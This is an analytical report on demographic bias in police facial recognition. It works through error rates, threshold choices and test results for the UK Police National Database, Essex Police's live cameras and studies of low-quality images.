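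Whether a difference is "undetectable" also depends on the size of the test. The trial with Black and white men ran 100,000 non-mated searches per group. At an FPIR of 0.3%, that yields about 300 false positives in each group, and chance could hide a difference of about 17%. At an FPIR of 0.03%, it yields about 30 in each, and chance could hide a difference of around 65%. Tests of that size can rule out a tenfold gap at either setting, but they can't establish equality at 0.03%.

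So the first argument holds for particular search products. It doesn't extend to accurate algorithms in general, as the CloudWalk result shows.

The argument about absolute rates depends on what the rate counts. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with an FMR of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men. These rates are for one-to-one comparisons, such as those at a passport gate. A Black woman using another Black woman's passport there would get through once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for a white man using another white man's. Because impostors are rare at the gate and the error mainly harms its owner, it is reasonable to say that the difference matters little to honest travellers.

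In a search, the software has to reject every stranger in the database, and a false alert can get a bystander stopped or thrown out. The table below applies the same tenfold ratio to 100,000 innocent people in each of two groups. For the last row, the software checks each person against a database of 10,000 images of their own group, one image at a time.

| What the rate counts | First group | Second group | People with a false alert |
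|---|---|---|---|
| Searches (FPIR) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1 and 10 |
| Searches (FPIR) | 1% | 10% | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Comparisons (FMR) | 0.001% | 0.01% | about 9,500 and 63,000 |

The same ratio gives the second group nine extra false alerts in the first row and 9,000 in the second. A ratio without a base rate is therefore nearly useless for judging harm, as the association implied. But a low base rate is reassuring only if it is measured per search. The first and last rows have the same two percentages, but their false alert counts differ by thousands.

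Most real searches would produce fewer false matches than the last row shows, because an operator would normally choose a stricter threshold. Grother gives a more realistic example, in which a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with 500 known cheats at an FMR of one in a million and gets about five false alerts a day. If the vendor measured that rate on one group, but the visitors and cheats all belonged to another group with an FMR ten times higher, the casino would get about fifty. Its staff could probably check fifty photographs a day, but in a football stadium with a longer watchlist, the same tenfold increase could produce more alerts than staff could review.

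When investigators search without a threshold, neither side's figures matter much, and any unfairness comes from how the reviewers treat the candidates.

NIST advises customers to test the system they operate and to set the threshold on whichever group has the highest FPIR. If that group's rate is the advertised 0.2%, every other group's will be 0.2% or lower. This causes more missed matches, a trade-off that British police have faced with their national database.

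## The UK Police National Database: raising and lowering a threshold

Police forces across the United Kingdom share the Police National Database, a records system that holds about 19 million custody photographs of people they have detained, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system's face search. POST puts the number of facial records at over 16.5 million. An officer submits a still from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media, and Cognitec's software returns the most similar custody photographs. A trained operator compares the faces. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

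The police raised the threshold for these searches in 2024 and soon lowered it again. Some figures from both periods are public, and so is a laboratory test of the same software at five thresholds.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The 401 volunteers came from acting and extras agencies or were police cadets under 18. In 2022 they had posed for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary camera shots, and taken selfies. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the database included an added portrait of the volunteer, and 3,914 non-mated searches, in which it did not.

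With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches (searches for people who are in the database). The threshold is needed mainly when police search for someone who isn't in the database, because any candidate the software returns is then wrong.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
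| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the true positive identification rate (TPIR) by 1.6 percentage points but makes false positives more than ten times as common. False positives increase much more for some groups than for others. At 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 or over.

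In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey describe the difference in false positive rates between Black and white women as almost a hundredfold at certain settings. That ratio is uncertain because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, which is what a single false positive would produce. At a threshold of 0.75, where both groups had many errors, the ratio was about 12, and at 0.70 it was about 5. The gap itself is not in doubt, since NPL calculated that chance alone would produce so large a difference between white subjects and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

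In this kind of search, a false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. NPL therefore also counted whose photographs came back in non-mated searches, giving equal weight to probe images from each of the six groups. A threshold of 0.70 protected everybody to some extent, but it protected white men far more. With no threshold, the top candidate was a Black woman in 20 of every 100 searches and a white man in 13. With the threshold, only 34 of every 100 searches returned anybody, and the top candidate was a Black woman in about 13 of those and a white man in about one.

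However, the police do not search for the six groups equally often. When NPL reweighted the probe images to match arrest figures, white men became the largest group among the top candidates at the 0.70 threshold, making up 29%, and Black women fell to 9%. NPL concluded that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

### Why a higher threshold moved the inequality

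At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false positives for any group. The groups differed instead in their true positive identification rate (TPIR), which was 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 changes which differences between groups appear in the error rates. Each group has two sets of scores. One contains the highest score from each non-mated search, in which the person is not in the database, and the other contains the scores between two photographs of the same person. In this test, over 97% of the non-mated scores were below 0.80 and about 92% of the same-person scores were above 0.90. At a threshold of 0.80, some non-mated scores are still high enough to produce false positives, so differences between groups in those scores lead to unequal false positive rates. Almost all the same-person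 scores are above 0.80, so differences between groups in those scores have little effect. At 0.90, every non-mated score is below the threshold, but so are some same-person scores, so the groups differ only in their rates of missed matches.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | Missed matches at 0.80 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
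| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Black women had the most false positives at 0.80, but at 0.90 the software missed Black men more often than any other group, though the difference between Black men and Black women fell just short of statistical significance. The combined figures for Black subjects do not show these differences between men and women.

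Asian men had many false positives and very few missed matches, as they would if all their scores ran high. A stricter threshold for them alone would bring both rates closer to those of white men. This wouldn't work for Black women, because their scores ran high when the software compared photos of different people but not when it compared photos of the same person. A threshold strict enough to bring their false positive rate down to that of white women would make the software miss matches more often for Black women than for white women.

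The errors also harm different people. A false positive can draw an innocent person into an investigation. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which doesn't harm the suspect but may harm the victim of the crime. Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore replaces one inequality with a different kind of inequality.

A threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise for these photographs. At that setting, the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database, and NPL judged the remaining differences in FPIR not statistically significant.

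### The police raise the threshold and lower it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

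According to the documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender, but has a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of limited benefit. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias, and added that incorrect matches also waste police time.

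The forces' stronger argument for a lower threshold is that a possible match is only a lead, which two people are supposed to check before anyone acts on it. If they check well, a false candidate wastes a few minutes, while a missed true match may lose the police the whole case. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But the argument depends entirely on the checking, which NPL did not test, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a wrong match.

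The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The *Summary* states that, at the police's operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. NPL's results suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large. The Home Office describes these differences as affecting some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

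Some bias was evident before 2024. Home Office tests after a 2021 upgrade of the algorithm found a sevenfold increase in correct matches but also more false positives for women than for men. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the problem only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

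### What the fall from 56% to 14% shows

Out of every 100 searches, 42 that would previously have returned at least one candidate now returned none. The forces treated these as lost leads, but a lead here means any search that returns a candidate above the threshold, whether or not the candidate is the right person.

Two extreme cases fit the figures equally well. In the first, 14 of the original 56 searches found the right person and the other 42 returned only wrong matches, so the higher threshold removed only errors. In the second, all 56 found the right person, and the higher threshold lost three quarters of those correct results.

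NPL's results favour the first case, if police images resemble the volunteers' photographs. Suppose the police raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. On NPL's figures, if 56 searches had found the right person at the lower setting, about 52 would still do so at the higher one, far more than 14. Working backwards from 14 gives a similar answer. If the higher setting allowed almost no false positives and found 92% of the people in the database, then only about 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and about 41 of the original 56 searches would have returned false matches.

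But police images are often much worse than the volunteers', which lowers same-person scores, so many true matches may have scored between the old threshold and the new one. The forces' complaint that the searches had become less useful is weak evidence of this. It came from people who follow up the results, but a shorter list would seem less useful to them even if only false matches had been removed.

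The police could have checked old cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, and counted how many correct matches scored between the two thresholds. Doing the same for cases where the top candidate turned out to be wrong would have shown how many errors the higher threshold prevented. The figures in the NPCC documents count searches with results, without separating correct matches from incorrect ones.

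### Better photographs and a smaller database

NPL's test was easier than real police work. Its photographers retook smartphone pictures if they were out of focus or blurred by movement, or if the subject's eyes were closed. Every probe image had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Lighting and backgrounds varied, and some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats, but no probe image showed a distant figure on a security camera. The volunteers' reference portraits also came from the same 2022 collection as the probe images, whereas a custody photograph may be many years old.

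The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one. For 19 million photographs, the simple formula that links FPIR to database size would turn the 2.7% at 0.80 into about 94%, and the 0.2% at 0.85 into about 19%. The 94% figure can't be right for the police searches of 2024. If 94% of non-mated searches and nearly all mated ones had returned a possible match, the overall share would have been far higher than 56%. Perhaps the police threshold was above 0.80, or poor images lowered the strangers' scores too. Either way, nobody can work out the false positive rate in police use from the laboratory rate and the size of the database.

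The mix of people in the database also matters. NPL's test database had equal numbers from each of its six groups, but in the arrest figures that NPL cites, about 69% of the people in those groups were white men and about 1% were Black women. If the national database has a similar mix, it holds roughly six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, but more than 400 times as many of white men. The software mostly confuses people with others of their own group, so a white man would be compared with far more potential lookalikes than in the test. The real gap between the two groups could therefore be much narrower than the one NPL measured, or even reversed. Measuring it would require a test on the national database or on one with the same mix.

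### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and planned to start using it in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports a test using the same photographs and searches as the Cognitec test. This time the highest score for any stranger, 3,051, was below the lowest score for two photographs of the same person, 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everybody who was in the database and returned no strangers, so error rates did not differ between demographic groups.

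Inequalities reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the overall FPIR was 5.0%, with 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Only the differences between age groups were statistically significant at this threshold. At 7,727, the TPIR was 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for white and 92.5% for Black subjects. Idemia's algorithm is still much more even than Cognitec's. Black women's FPIR was about three times white women's at 2,010, compared with at least twelve times at the Cognitec thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80.

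A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The *Summary* makes a narrower claim, that the algorithm can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Such a setting may not exist in police use. A hundred times as many reference photographs will tend to raise the strangers' highest scores, and poor images will lower the same-person scores, so the empty range between 3,052 and 3,981 could shrink or vanish. Idemia has products that adjust scores to the size of the database, which may limit the rise in strangers' scores but not the effect of poor images.

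The police will have to choose a new threshold, because Cognitec's scores go up to 1, while Idemia's go into the thousands. If a threshold of 3,500 returns too few candidates for security camera stills, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower one as they had in 2024.

### The inspectors' report and the planned law

The Home Office answered the findings about Cognitec mainly by pointing to human checks. Police reissued training and guidance to remind operators of these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate had advocated the technology, and in 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" it and to search the database before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported.

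Its report of November 2026 was critical. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Some forces also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the best argument for the lower threshold, that careful reviewers would catch the extra false matches.

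Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% from before the threshold went up, if the NPCC counted the same way in 2024. A lower threshold, a larger database or different images could each explain the rise. As in 2024, the percentage does not measure how often the right person was among the candidates.

The government set out plans for legislation the same month. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and obligations for those who use the technology. The statute would also create an independent body to take over the work of the existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the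 legislation would come through the Police Reform Bill, and that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. The threshold is an obvious candidate for a safeguard because in 2024 the police chiefs could raise it to reduce a known bias and lower it again within weeks, without publishing either number or evidence of how many true matches were at stake.

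## Live facial recognition in Essex: laboratory and street results at one setting

Essex Police has run live facial recognition from marked vans since August 2024. Cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, and officers can stop a person whose similarity score reaches 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. The algorithm comes from the Israeli company Corsight. In tests at a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reported a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%, while researchers at the University of Cambridge measured 50.7%.

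### How Essex chose 55

British practice on thresholds for live facial recognition goes back to NPL's 2023 test of NEC's NeoFace. At 0.58 and 0.56, just below the default threshold of 0.6, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white volunteers set off false alerts, so Mansfield advised police to use 0.6 or above where they could. That advice was about NEC's scale and doesn't apply to Corsight's. Essex Police had bought Corsight's software but still wrote "0.6 or above" into an early impact assessment, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* points out.

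The force's own evidence was weak. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) describes a July 2024 trial with police officers that produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45. The force judged that setting safe and chose 55 as a further precaution. On NPL's later figures, a false alert at 45 would occur about once in 8,300 passes with a watchlist of 1,800, so the trial would have needed about 25,000 passes to have a good chance of producing one. Corsight had also supplied a figure for demographic bias that it attributed to NIST. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support that figure.

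### Old footage and working cameras

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused video from the NEC test. The video showed the volunteers from the Police National Database test walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, usually ten times each. For the mated searches, the testers added a portrait of each volunteer, taken on the day of the walk, to about 180,000 custody photographs.

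| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 180,000 images | False alerts | Volunteers who caused them | FPIR expected with 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 | 1 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Press reports quote a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.017% for a watchlist of 18,000, which is the measured rate of 0.17% divided by ten. The measured rate is based on seven false alerts involving three people. The group averages imply that one of them, a Black woman, triggered five of the seven, on half of her walks.

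In February 2025, the Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey sent 188 actors past working cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, with the threshold set at 55. Watchlist size is unlikely to explain why they found so many more misses than NPL did, because a longer list barely affects TPIR and NPL's list was about ninety times as long as the force's usual one. The software version might explain some of the difference. NPL tested Apollo 4, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes both studies as tests of the force's algorithm and doesn't give a version for either.

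Conditions probably matter more. NPL had newly taken, custody-style portraits, and its volunteers walked on bright summer days and were told not to look down at their phones or bunch into a large group. Live software must also respond within seconds, and Mansfield notes that it may have to skip faces or video frames in a crowd. A replay does not necessarily impose the same time limit. Even on the 2022 footage, TPIR ranged from 84% at one Oxford Street deployment to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

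Still, none of this obviously accounts for a drop of nearly 40 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 lowered the rate by only 11 points in NPL's test, so the Chelmsford scores must have been much lower, or the cameras must have failed to capture many usable faces. NPL's 89% figure includes walks on which the software logged no face, which it counted as misses.

In November 2025 the Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises Essex public services, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. The force later said in a public account that both studies showed the algorithm performing "at a high level", but the account omits both TPIRs and does not explain the difference.

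### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

The Cambridge team found that the software recognised Black actors more often than white actors, by about 10 in every 100, according to Jennings. The researchers called the difference statistically significant, meaning that a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance if the software treated the groups alike. In NPL's test at a setting of 55, the software recognised Black volunteers on 90.8% of walks and white volunteers on 87.6%. NPL reported that the differences between ethnic groups were not significant.

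NPL's result doesn't rule out a real gap. Each of those two averages has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the true difference could lie anywhere from about 1 point in favour of white volunteers to 7 points in favour of Black volunteers. At a threshold of 40 the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%, the same 3.2-point gap, but there NPL did find the ethnic differences significant. The volunteers' individual results varied less at that threshold, which made the gap easier to distinguish from chance.

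The widest gap NPL found at a setting of 55 was between Black men, at 94.3%, and white men, at 86.5%. This difference would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but six groups make 15 pairs, and the widest of 15 gaps will often look large by chance. More Black volunteers also attended the Piccadilly Circus session, which had the best results of the five, so part of the gap comes from which session people attended.

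The two teams may have measured the same underlying difference. A small shift in a group's scores changes the recognition rate much more when the threshold falls in the middle of those scores than when nearly all of them are above it. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift that produces a 10-point gap around a TPIR of 50% produces a gap of just under 5 points around 89%, which is compatible with NPL's figures.

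### Six false alerts in Chelmsford

The Cambridge team misidentified very few people, but four of the six were Black, report Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Black people made up about one in four of the sample. If each false alert were an independent draw with a one-in-four chance of involving a Black person, the chance of four or more out of six would be

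15 × (1/4)^4 × (3/4)^2 + 6 × (1/4)^5 × (3/4) + (1/4)^6 ≈ 0.04.

The Cambridge report calls the pattern "unlikely to be due to chance alone", which is reasonable if six different actors were involved. But repeated passes by one actor are not independent, as the woman with five false alerts in NPL's test illustrates. If one Black actor had caused three of the four alerts, the evidence would consist of four people, two of them Black, and chance would produce at least two Black people out of four about 26% of the time.

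NPL's results at lower thresholds make a real difference more likely. At 40, FPIR was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women, a gap far too large to be chance. At 55, Black volunteers caused six of the seven false alerts and white volunteers none, but with only three people involved, the test could hardly have detected a difference. Corsight's scores may run high for Black people, which would explain their higher rates of both correct and false matches. Cognitec's software had the opposite problem at a strict threshold, missing Black men most often, so a force can't assume that one product's bias will reappear in another.

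Essex Police states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge finding. The low error rates are a better defence. NPL's figure for Black women at a threshold of 55, scaled to a watchlist of 1,800, is about 1 in 12,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in national police guidance. Even a real difference between groups could therefore affect very few people.

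### The pause and the return to 55

Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days, while the force publicly attributes it to the Cambridge results.

The false alerts cast doubt on the laboratory results. In the first, someone had uploaded an image of only 1.9 kilobytes. The system should have rejected it, because Corsight had reconfigured the software after a thumbnail caused an earlier false alert in Southend. In the second, the photograph was of reasonable quality and the match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46. NPL had seen no false alert above 61, so a score of 75 would have seemed safe, but even raising the threshold to 75 would not have prevented this alert.

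Essex Police attributes all its false alerts to poor-quality images. The force now requires faces in watchlist photographs to be at least 100 pixels wide, and has raised the minimum for faces on camera from 50 pixels to 60. A minimum width can exclude thumbnails but may still admit a sharp photograph taken from the side.

Corsight also adjusted the algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the difference in TPIR between groups. Jennings dates NPL's testing to May 2025, three months before the pause, so both studies almost certainly concern the earlier software. The update therefore weakens their support for a threshold of 55. Corsight could have narrowed the gap by raising white people's scores, in which case the software would find more of them and might produce more false alerts, or by lowering Black people's scores, in which case it would miss some of those it previously found.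 Either change could make results at 55 more equal between groups, but with different error rates from those the studies measured.

Software updates can have large effects. Mansfield cites a TPIR of about 72% and an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000 for earlier versions of NeoFace with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, compared with 89% and 1 in 6,000 for the later version with a watchlist of 10,000. Some of that improvement may come from different test conditions. For Corsight's update, NPL could isolate the software's effect on the rates by running the 2022 footage through the new version.

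The force asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, how to interpret the two studies. He advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional operational need, or above 55, because police would then miss dangerous offenders. He said the force could use 51, but that recognising 1.7% more listed people was not necessarily worth raising the false alarm rate by 0.23%.

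Those percentages apply to different groups, and very few people who pass a van are on the watchlist. Before the pause, Essex scanned about 34,000 faces and had about 4.6 correct alerts per deployment. If NPL's rates applied on the street, lowering the threshold to 51 would add roughly one correct alert every eleven deployments and one false alert in nearly every deployment. On those figures, Taylor is right to be cautious.

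At NPL's rates, the 2.6 million faces scanned before the pause would have produced about 50 false alerts, but the force recorded four on the street. The Cambridge results also suggest that a threshold of 55 misses far more listed people than NPL found. If false alerts are rarer and misses more common than in NPL's test, a lower threshold looks better, and the Cambridge researchers recommended one. Whether Taylor's advice is right therefore depends on the unresolved question of which test better represents an Essex high street.

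Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 when it resumed deployments in April 2026. Under its facial recognition technology (FRT) procedure, the force ordinarily sets the threshold at or above the value where "no FRT System bias is detected" (Essex Police, 2026). Because a small test is less likely to detect bias than a large one, a force could satisfy this rule at a lower threshold by testing fewer people.

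### What street results can reveal

By midsummer the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and reported 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is weak evidence that the update helped, because at the earlier rate of four false alerts in 2.6 million faces, the force would have had a better than even chance of seeing none in 353,000. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also too loose to be much of a test, because it would have permitted 353 false alerts, about twice the total number of alerts.

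A count of zero also depends on how police classify alerts. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts. If an operator accepts a match but officers don't stop the person, no identity check can show that the match was wrong. Essex Police lists one "incorrect intervention" in its figures for individual deployments, on a day with no incorrect alerts. That could be a recording error, or officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

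Some of the published rates are wrong. The force's website equates a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. NPL measured a rate of 0.17% with a watchlist of 180,000, while the one in 57,000 figure is for a watchlist of 1,800.

Records of alerts and arrests don't include the listed people whom the software missed, so nobody can calculate TPIR from them without knowing how many listed people walked past. Correct alerts rose from about 4.6 per deployment before the pause to 7.9 afterwards, even though the cameras scanned fewer than half as many faces each time. The updated software may recognise more people, or the police may have put more local suspects on the watchlist or parked the vans in better places.

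The same gap in the records weakens the force's check for bias. Essex Police reviewed its earlier deployments and found no sign of a disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. Because the review covered only people the software had flagged, it can't show whether the software missed more white people than Black people. Even a rough comparison would require the demographic make-up of the watchlists, which the force does not routinely record.

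Replaying footage at a lower threshold can give some idea of who was missed. After the false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force reran the day's video at 40. The replay produced alerts for nine people, including the five from the live deployment, one of whom was the false match. The four new matches appeared to be people on the watchlist, though staff could not be certain. If they were, the live deployment, at a threshold of 55, had caught at most four of eight, close to the Cambridge rate. But NPL's FPIR at 40 implies about eight false alerts in a crowd of that size, so some or all of the four could have been lookalikes.

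Testers can avoid this uncertainty by adding volunteers to the watchlist and counting their walks past the cameras, because they then know who should have set off an alert. The Cambridge team did this with the earlier software. Repeating the test with the new version, and replaying the same video at several thresholds, would show how many listed people Essex now misses at 55 and how many it would find at 50.

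## Blurred and low-resolution images: a threshold calibrated on good photographs

The two Essex studies differed in too many other ways for anyone to say how much of the gap between them came from poor images. In a laboratory, researchers can degrade good photographs by a known amount and repeat the same searches. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) did this for 36 combinations of reference database and image quality in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*.

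### One threshold for sharp and damaged photographs

The study used booking photographs of 12,926 Black men from MORPH, a research collection. The probes were the latest photographs of 2,123 of these men. Each man's older photographs were in the database for the mated search and absent for the non-mated one. Four of the nine databases covered all the men, with one to four photographs per man. The other five covered between 2,500 and 12,500 men, with two photographs per man. Each probe came in four versions: the original, a moderately blurred copy, and copies shrunk to 18 × 18 and 14 × 14 pixels. The smallest copies had about 5 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 200 in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database software.

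For every search, the software had to decide whether the man was in the database at all. The researchers compared three rules:

- Fixed threshold: using the original photographs and the database with two photographs of every man, they found the score at which the two kinds of error were equally common. It was 0.495, and they applied it everywhere.
- Re-tuned threshold: they repeated that procedure for each of the 36 combinations. This requires knowing the right answers, so it is a benchmark and not something an operator could do.
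- Agreement: ten separately trained face recognition networks, or matchers, ran each search. The rule accepted a search only if all ten ranked the same man first, whatever his score.

The table gives results for the database used to set the fixed threshold. "Accepted" is the share of mated searches in which the rule correctly classified the man as being in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches in which it wrongly did so.

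| Probe image | Fixed: accepted | Fixed: FPIR | Re-tuned: accepted | Re-tuned: FPIR | Agreement: accepted | Agreement: FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100% | 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 34.9% | 33.0% | 1.6% |

Across all nine databases, the system at the fixed threshold recognised between 0.6% and 1.7% of the enrolled men at the smallest image size and rejected practically everybody else. With moderate damage, it recognised 23% to 45%. Damage lowers the score between two photographs of the same man, so a threshold just below those scores on good photographs is far above them on damaged ones. For the database in the table, the best threshold fell from 0.495 to 0.373 and then to 0.322 as damage increased.

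An operator who monitored only false alerts would see none, while the system missed nearly everyone it was supposed to find. If the operator noticed the misses and lowered the threshold to suit the worst images, about one in three non-mated searches would return a false match (re-tuned column).

Essex Police's minimum width of 60 pixels for a face on camera would exclude both sizes of damaged image, so the figure of under 2% isn't a forecast for live cameras. But investigators searching with a still from a shop's security camera may have nothing better.

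An operator can measure a probe image's resolution when it arrives, and the best threshold depended mostly on image quality and only slightly on the database. Pangelinan and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that no operator could re-tune the threshold for each search because nobody knows in advance what condition a probe will arrive in. A table of thresholds for different quality levels, prepared from test searches, would recover many of the misses. It would not help much at 14 × 14 pixels, where the scores for strangers and for the right man overlap so much that even the best threshold gives the wrong result in about a third of searches, both when the man is in the database and when he is not.

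Image quality also depends on more than resolution. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that digitally adding dark glasses to a sharp photograph reduced accuracy about as much as strong blur or a reduction to 37 × 37 pixels. A sharpness check would pass such a photograph. The effects added up when the researchers combined sunglasses with blur or low resolution. Adding sunglasses to all the reference photographs as well recovered about 38% of the accuracy lost to sunglasses.

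### What agreement costs

Agreement among matchers looks attractive because it uses no score. In searches at 14 × 14 pixels for men who were in the database, when all ten matchers agreed on a candidate, he was the right man 97% to 99% of the time. The re-tuned threshold accepted more of these searches, but the top candidate was the right man in only 66% to 84% of those it accepted, depending on the database.

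How much this matters depends on how often the police search for people who aren't in the database. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches with images this poor, 100 of them for people in the database. On the table's figures, the re-tuned threshold would return about 380 names, of which at most 54 would be right, so at least six in seven would be wrong. Agreement would find fewer of the right people, but about 32 of the roughly 47 names it returned would be right.

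On good photographs, by contrast, the fixed threshold does better than agreement. In 1,000 searches with the same mix, the threshold would wrongly name about 2 people and agreement about 55, and both would find essentially everyone who was there. Pangelinan and colleagues describe this as a loss of a few points of accuracy, which is true of the average over mated and non-mated searches, but the number of people wrongly named rises roughly thirtyfold. An agency could use a threshold for sharp photographs and agreement for poor ones, but it would then have to decide how poor a photograph must be before it switches.

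The agreement rule also has a setting, the number of matchers. With two matchers instead of ten, the rule accepted 52% to 69% of the mated searches at the smallest size, but also 24% to 29% of the non-mated ones. Adding matchers therefore works much like raising a threshold. The best accuracy came from three or four matchers for the worst images and at least ten for the originals. Even so, the rule works far better than a fixed score when image quality changes.

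The experiment has other limits:

- All the men belonged to one demographic group, so it can't show whether agreement is fair across groups.
- The damage was artificial and came one kind at a time, whereas a real still may combine blur, shadow, a turned head and a hat.
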